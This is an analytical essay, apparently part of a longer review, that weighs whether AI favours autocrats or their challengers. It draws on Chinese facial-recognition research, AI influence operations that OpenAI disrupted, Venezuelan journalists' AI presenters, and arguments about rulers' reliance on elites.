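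Not every AI company protects its leader in this way. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The staff's freedom to leave, which Naím expects to weaken bosses, helped Altman get his job back.

Utrata is more interested in how founders use power. A company that runs a government's computers can switch them off without having to persuade an official, as a lobbyist must. Amazon's cloud division said in 2020 that more than 6,000 government agencies used it, and the CIA was among its customers. Musk's team at DOGE got access to the Treasury code that controls payments such as tax refunds. Utrata thinks the administration wanted this access so that it could stop spending that Congress had already approved. Very few people have to obey for this kind of power to work. Still, Utrata treats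 a cloud company's threat to shut down a government as a future possibility, and any company that carried out such a threat would give its other government customers an urgent reason to leave.

Musk's time in government is also the forum's best evidence for Naím. Protesters who could not vote him out boycotted his car company, Tesla, and the boycott spread to 250 cities. By early April 2025 Tesla's shares had lost nearly half their value since December, and analysts at JPMorgan blamed the fall on his political role. He left the government at the end of May, and his public feud with Trump broke out days later. Thousands of small actors had hurt the richest man in the world, much as Naím would predict. Lockwood is less convinced, because the cuts to foreign aid had already happened and Musk kept his companies, including the one whose satellites had given him influence over a war before he held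 any office.

Over longer periods, the leading companies' positions look fragile. Daniel Drezner reports in the forum that none of the ten most valuable companies of 1980, and only one of the ten from 2000, was still in the top ten in 2025. Eight of the ten largest economies of 1980, and all ten from 2000, were still in theirs. The company figures are good evidence for Naím because they measure how many companies were replaced by newcomers, not changes in rank within the top ten. However, they don't show that turnover is speeding up, and lately it may have slowed. Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook were the world's five most valuable companies in August 2016, and all five were still in the top ten nine years later. The AI boom brought a new company, Nvidia, to the top of the list, but Nvidia sells chips to the others.

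## Does AI favor autocrats or their challengers?

Naím has said that autocrats and their challengers can both use AI, but he hasn't said which will gain more. In *The Peril*, the introduction to *The Revenge of Power*, he counts AI among the trends that autocrats exploit, and says that even very old tools of power become much stronger when combined with new technology. He doesn't explain there what AI does for an autocrat, and none of the book's eleven chapter titles mentions AI or surveillance.

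He gave challengers equal weight when he spoke to Eric Farnsworth of the Americas Society/Council of the Americas (AS/COA). According to AS/COA, he repeated his Davos image of a double-edged sword and said that technologies "can be used by governments and activists". Farnsworth asked how democracy activists could make sure AI served democratic governments rather than authoritarianism and corruption. Naím recommended information, education and legislation, to make up for a vacuum in which autocrats had taken power over the past decade or so. This advice is sensible but not specific to AI. It is also least useful where the problem is worst, because activists who live under an autocrat can't pass laws and have little say over what schools teach.

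An autocrat could use AI to watch more people than the police can follow and to produce propaganda without hiring writers. AI might also replace some of the officials who could refuse an order. Challengers can use it to produce television programs cheaply, to speak through a face and voice that the police can't trace, and to search a million leaked documents quickly. The best evidence on these uses is about surveillance.

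### Facial recognition in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether facial recognition had reduced unrest in China. They identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats in news reports from 2014 to 2020, and collected almost three million government purchase contracts from 2013 to 2019. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of those contracts with facial-recognition companies.

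Security agencies bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest broke out. A simple comparison would therefore find a lot of AI in restless places and might suggest that AI causes protests. The researchers got around this by using the weather. On days when people were protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain helped to predict which other places would have unrest too. The researchers could then see whether the same favourable weather led to less unrest in prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, whose police already had more AI. In simplified form, their model was:

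unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (weather × AI) + controls

"Weather" is the amount of unrest that the conditions predict, and "AI" is the amount of AI that local security agencies had bought by the previous quarter. If AI suppresses unrest, *c* should be negative. The researchers estimated *b* at 0.92 and *c* at −0.23, so a one-standard-deviation increase in AI reduced the effect of the weather by 25%. Where the agencies had also bought surveillance cameras, the effect fell by more than half.

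Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. This suggests that police use mattered, rather than some general advantage of local governments that like technology. But the estimate of *c* is imprecise. Its standard error is half its size, and the estimate barely passes a lenient significance test in the basic version of the model. The researchers also credit AI with only part of the state's ability to coerce, not with most of China's political stability.

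They found that repression also helped the companies. Within two years of its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49 percent more software, including software for commercial customers. Such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. If foreign governments buy these products, the technology will spread to more states while power becomes more concentrated inside each of them. It is then not very useful to ask whether AI as a whole concentrates or disperses power.

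The data end before November 2022, when people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid rules. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) treat those protests as a failure of automated control. During the pandemic, a colour-coded "health code" decided whether people could travel or even leave home. In Henan province, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that many such grievances built up until people protested in the streets. On 7 December the government announced its biggest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began, though it also detained some of the protesters.

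Their general argument is about prediction. A system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime, would catch most of the ten and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. If the police pursue everyone on the list, they make enemies of innocent people, but if they raise the threshold for flagging someone, they miss real opponents. Citizens also invent new slang or leave their phones at home to avoid detection, and local officials falsify the figures they send to the capital.

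Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. Greater accuracy would, however. At 99.99 percent, the same scan produces about 100 false alarms, which a few officers could check by hand. Their stronger argument is that people adapt, so a system trained on last year's behaviour may never get near 99.99 percent. They also concede that AI works well when the police already have a suspect and only need to confirm the person's identity.

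That concession makes their argument easier to reconcile with the Chinese study. Police at a small local protest mostly need to identify the people there, and people who expect this may stay home. The method fails when the crowd is too big to punish. Iran installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, and many women kept breaking it. In January 2026 millions of people demonstrated in all 31 provinces. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have passed 30,000. The government kept its power, though that power had become, as Naím would say, harder to use.

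### Propaganda with few readers

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two foreign influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. They used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and to script audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They also generated social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies.

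The comments from fake citizens did worst, even though an endless supply of them is what many people feared most from AI. The articles did better because they reached the audience of a real publication. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that the Russians mostly used the chatbot to write reports for their bosses, in which they sometimes took credit for things they hadn't done.

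One of those reports described what OpenAI considers the widest-reaching influence operation it has found. The operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news report on one event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. Someone with a convincing letterhead could have done much of this in 1990, without AI. AI seems to have helped the Iranians more. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI made their English good enough for legitimate outlets to print, something they would have struggled to do a few years ago.

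OpenAI can only see what people do with its own products, and it may be catching the clumsier operators. Even so, its findings fit what others have concluded. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can make foreign campaigns bigger and better, but leaves open whether they change anyone's mind. Jackson and Woolley (2026), in *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia*, the Spanish version of an essay from the previous October, think events vindicated those who doubted predictions that AI-made falsehoods would overwhelm the 2024 elections. They argue that adding more material had limited value because the internet was already full of it, and that persuading people of what they already believe doesn't take sophisticated technology.

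This weakens one argument that AI favours autocrats, at least when they try to influence foreigners. It shows less about propaganda at home, where a ruler can also silence competing voices.

The concentration of AI in a few companies works against autocrats here. OpenAI could ban these operators because they depended on its servers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes an earlier case, in which ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But open-weight models, which let customers avoid relying on the leading AI companies, let governments do the same. No company can cut off a propagandist who runs such a model on a private computer.

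### Presenters the police cannot arrest

Venezuelan journalists used AI in a way that fits Naím's idea of micropowers well. In July 2024 the electoral authority declared that President Nicolás Maduro had won re-election, although the opposition's tally sheets from more than 80 percent of the voting machines showed him losing heavily. The government then arrested protesters and reporters. In August a group of news outlets, coordinated by the journalism organisation Connectas, began publishing bulletins read by two AI-generated presenters called El Pana and La Chama. This allowed the journalists who did the reporting to keep their faces and voices off camera.

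AI gave these journalists anonymity at very little cost, but they still needed a way to reach an audience, and that same month Maduro ordered a ten-day block on X, one of the networks where Venezuelans shared news. The government's side used the technology too. State television had shown pro-government clips with AI-generated presenters the year before. Maduro stayed in office until January 2026, when the United States removed him in a raid. The bulletins spread some news that the government wanted to stop, which is the sort of obstruction Naím expects from small actors, but they don't show that AI helps bring rulers down.

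The tally sheets probably hurt Maduro more, and AI had little to do with them. Volunteers collected them at polling stations, and the opposition put scans online for anyone to check. AI is useful when there are too many records for people to read. In 2021 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists used machine learning to help sort the Pandora Papers, a leak of almost 12 million files about offshore wealth. But somebody first has to leak the files or carry the tally sheets out of the polling station, and that person takes most of the risk.

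Challengers also have to choose whose AI to trust. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that many widely available open models come from companies in authoritarian countries, and that outsiders struggle to check them for bias or hidden restrictions. The best closed models are mostly American, and activists who use them have to send sensitive data to a company's servers and accept sudden changes in price or access. Despite their doubts about AI surveillance, Anastasopoulos and Lian think regimes still have the advantage because they have far more resources.

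### The people a ruler needs

Surveillance and propaganda change what a ruler can do to opponents, but AI could matter more if it lets rulers manage with fewer supporters. Beraja and colleagues found a hint of this among the Chinese police. A year after a department bought facial recognition, local police hiring was significantly lower, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. With fewer officers on the street, there are fewer people who might refuse to charge a crowd. Rulers still need some of them, however, and Iran's government needed thousands of armed men in 2026.

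Kaire (2026), a political scientist at Arizona State University, argues in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* that a new source of wealth lets a dictator bring in new allies and weaken the old elite of party officials and military officers. China's AI industry may be such a source. One of Xi Jinping's closest allies heads the commission that oversees science and technology, and the state promotes AI companies that share Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. If the people who get rich from AI owe their success to Xi, he needs the old elite less.

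Kaire offers this as a suspicion, and it is plausible. If true, it would count against Naím's claim that power has become easier to lose, because insiders are often best placed to remove a dictator. But under Kaire's own theory, dictators who open up their economies often crack down on outsiders to reassure a strong elite, and a leader with a weak elite has less need to do so. An AI boom could therefore make Xi safer in office while removing one of his reasons for repression.

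Jackson and Woolley apply a similar argument to democracies. They argue that rich elites tolerate voters' demands for redistribution partly because they need educated workers, and would have less reason to do so if AI did the work. They place this danger years or decades away, and it depends on job forecasts that may prove wrong. Yet it is harder to answer than the fear of fake videos. Activists can get AI as easily as anyone else, but that would not make strikes effective against employers who no longer need the workers.

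### Does "double-edged" predict anything?

Naím's remark that AI is a double-edged sword predicts almost nothing by itself. It is consistent with police using AI to break up a protest and with journalists using it to escape the police. It would be wrong only if AI helped one side exclusively, which few people expect. The idea isn't new either. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, note that people have had this argument about every landmark in computing since the first digital machines.

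In some cases, automation does little for either the powerful or their challengers. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal rules on equal treatment of internet traffic, and received 22 million. According to Jackson and Woolley, about a third came from automated accounts set up by telecoms companies and another third from a single computer science student. Although the student matched the companies in volume, neither gained much, and the people who had written in good faith became almost impossible to hear. Generative AI makes it easier to flood a public consultation in this way.

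Naím's books offer a fuller basis for an answer than the remark does. If micropowers mostly obstruct, as he argues in the first book, challengers with AI should embarrass and delay rulers much more often than they topple them. Venezuela fits this pattern, but it is only one country. The facial-recognition study is a poor test of the second book, because the Chinese Communist Party has no competitive elections to win and no independent courts to weaken. A comparable study of Hungary, India or El Salvador would test it more directly.

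Naím doesn't specify when each side wins, either in this remark or in *The Revenge of Power*. He could say, for example, that AI helps rulers against small, scattered protests but not against crowds too large to punish. The evidence from China and Iran is consistent with this claim. It would be proved wrong if a government stopped a nationwide uprising with surveillance alone.
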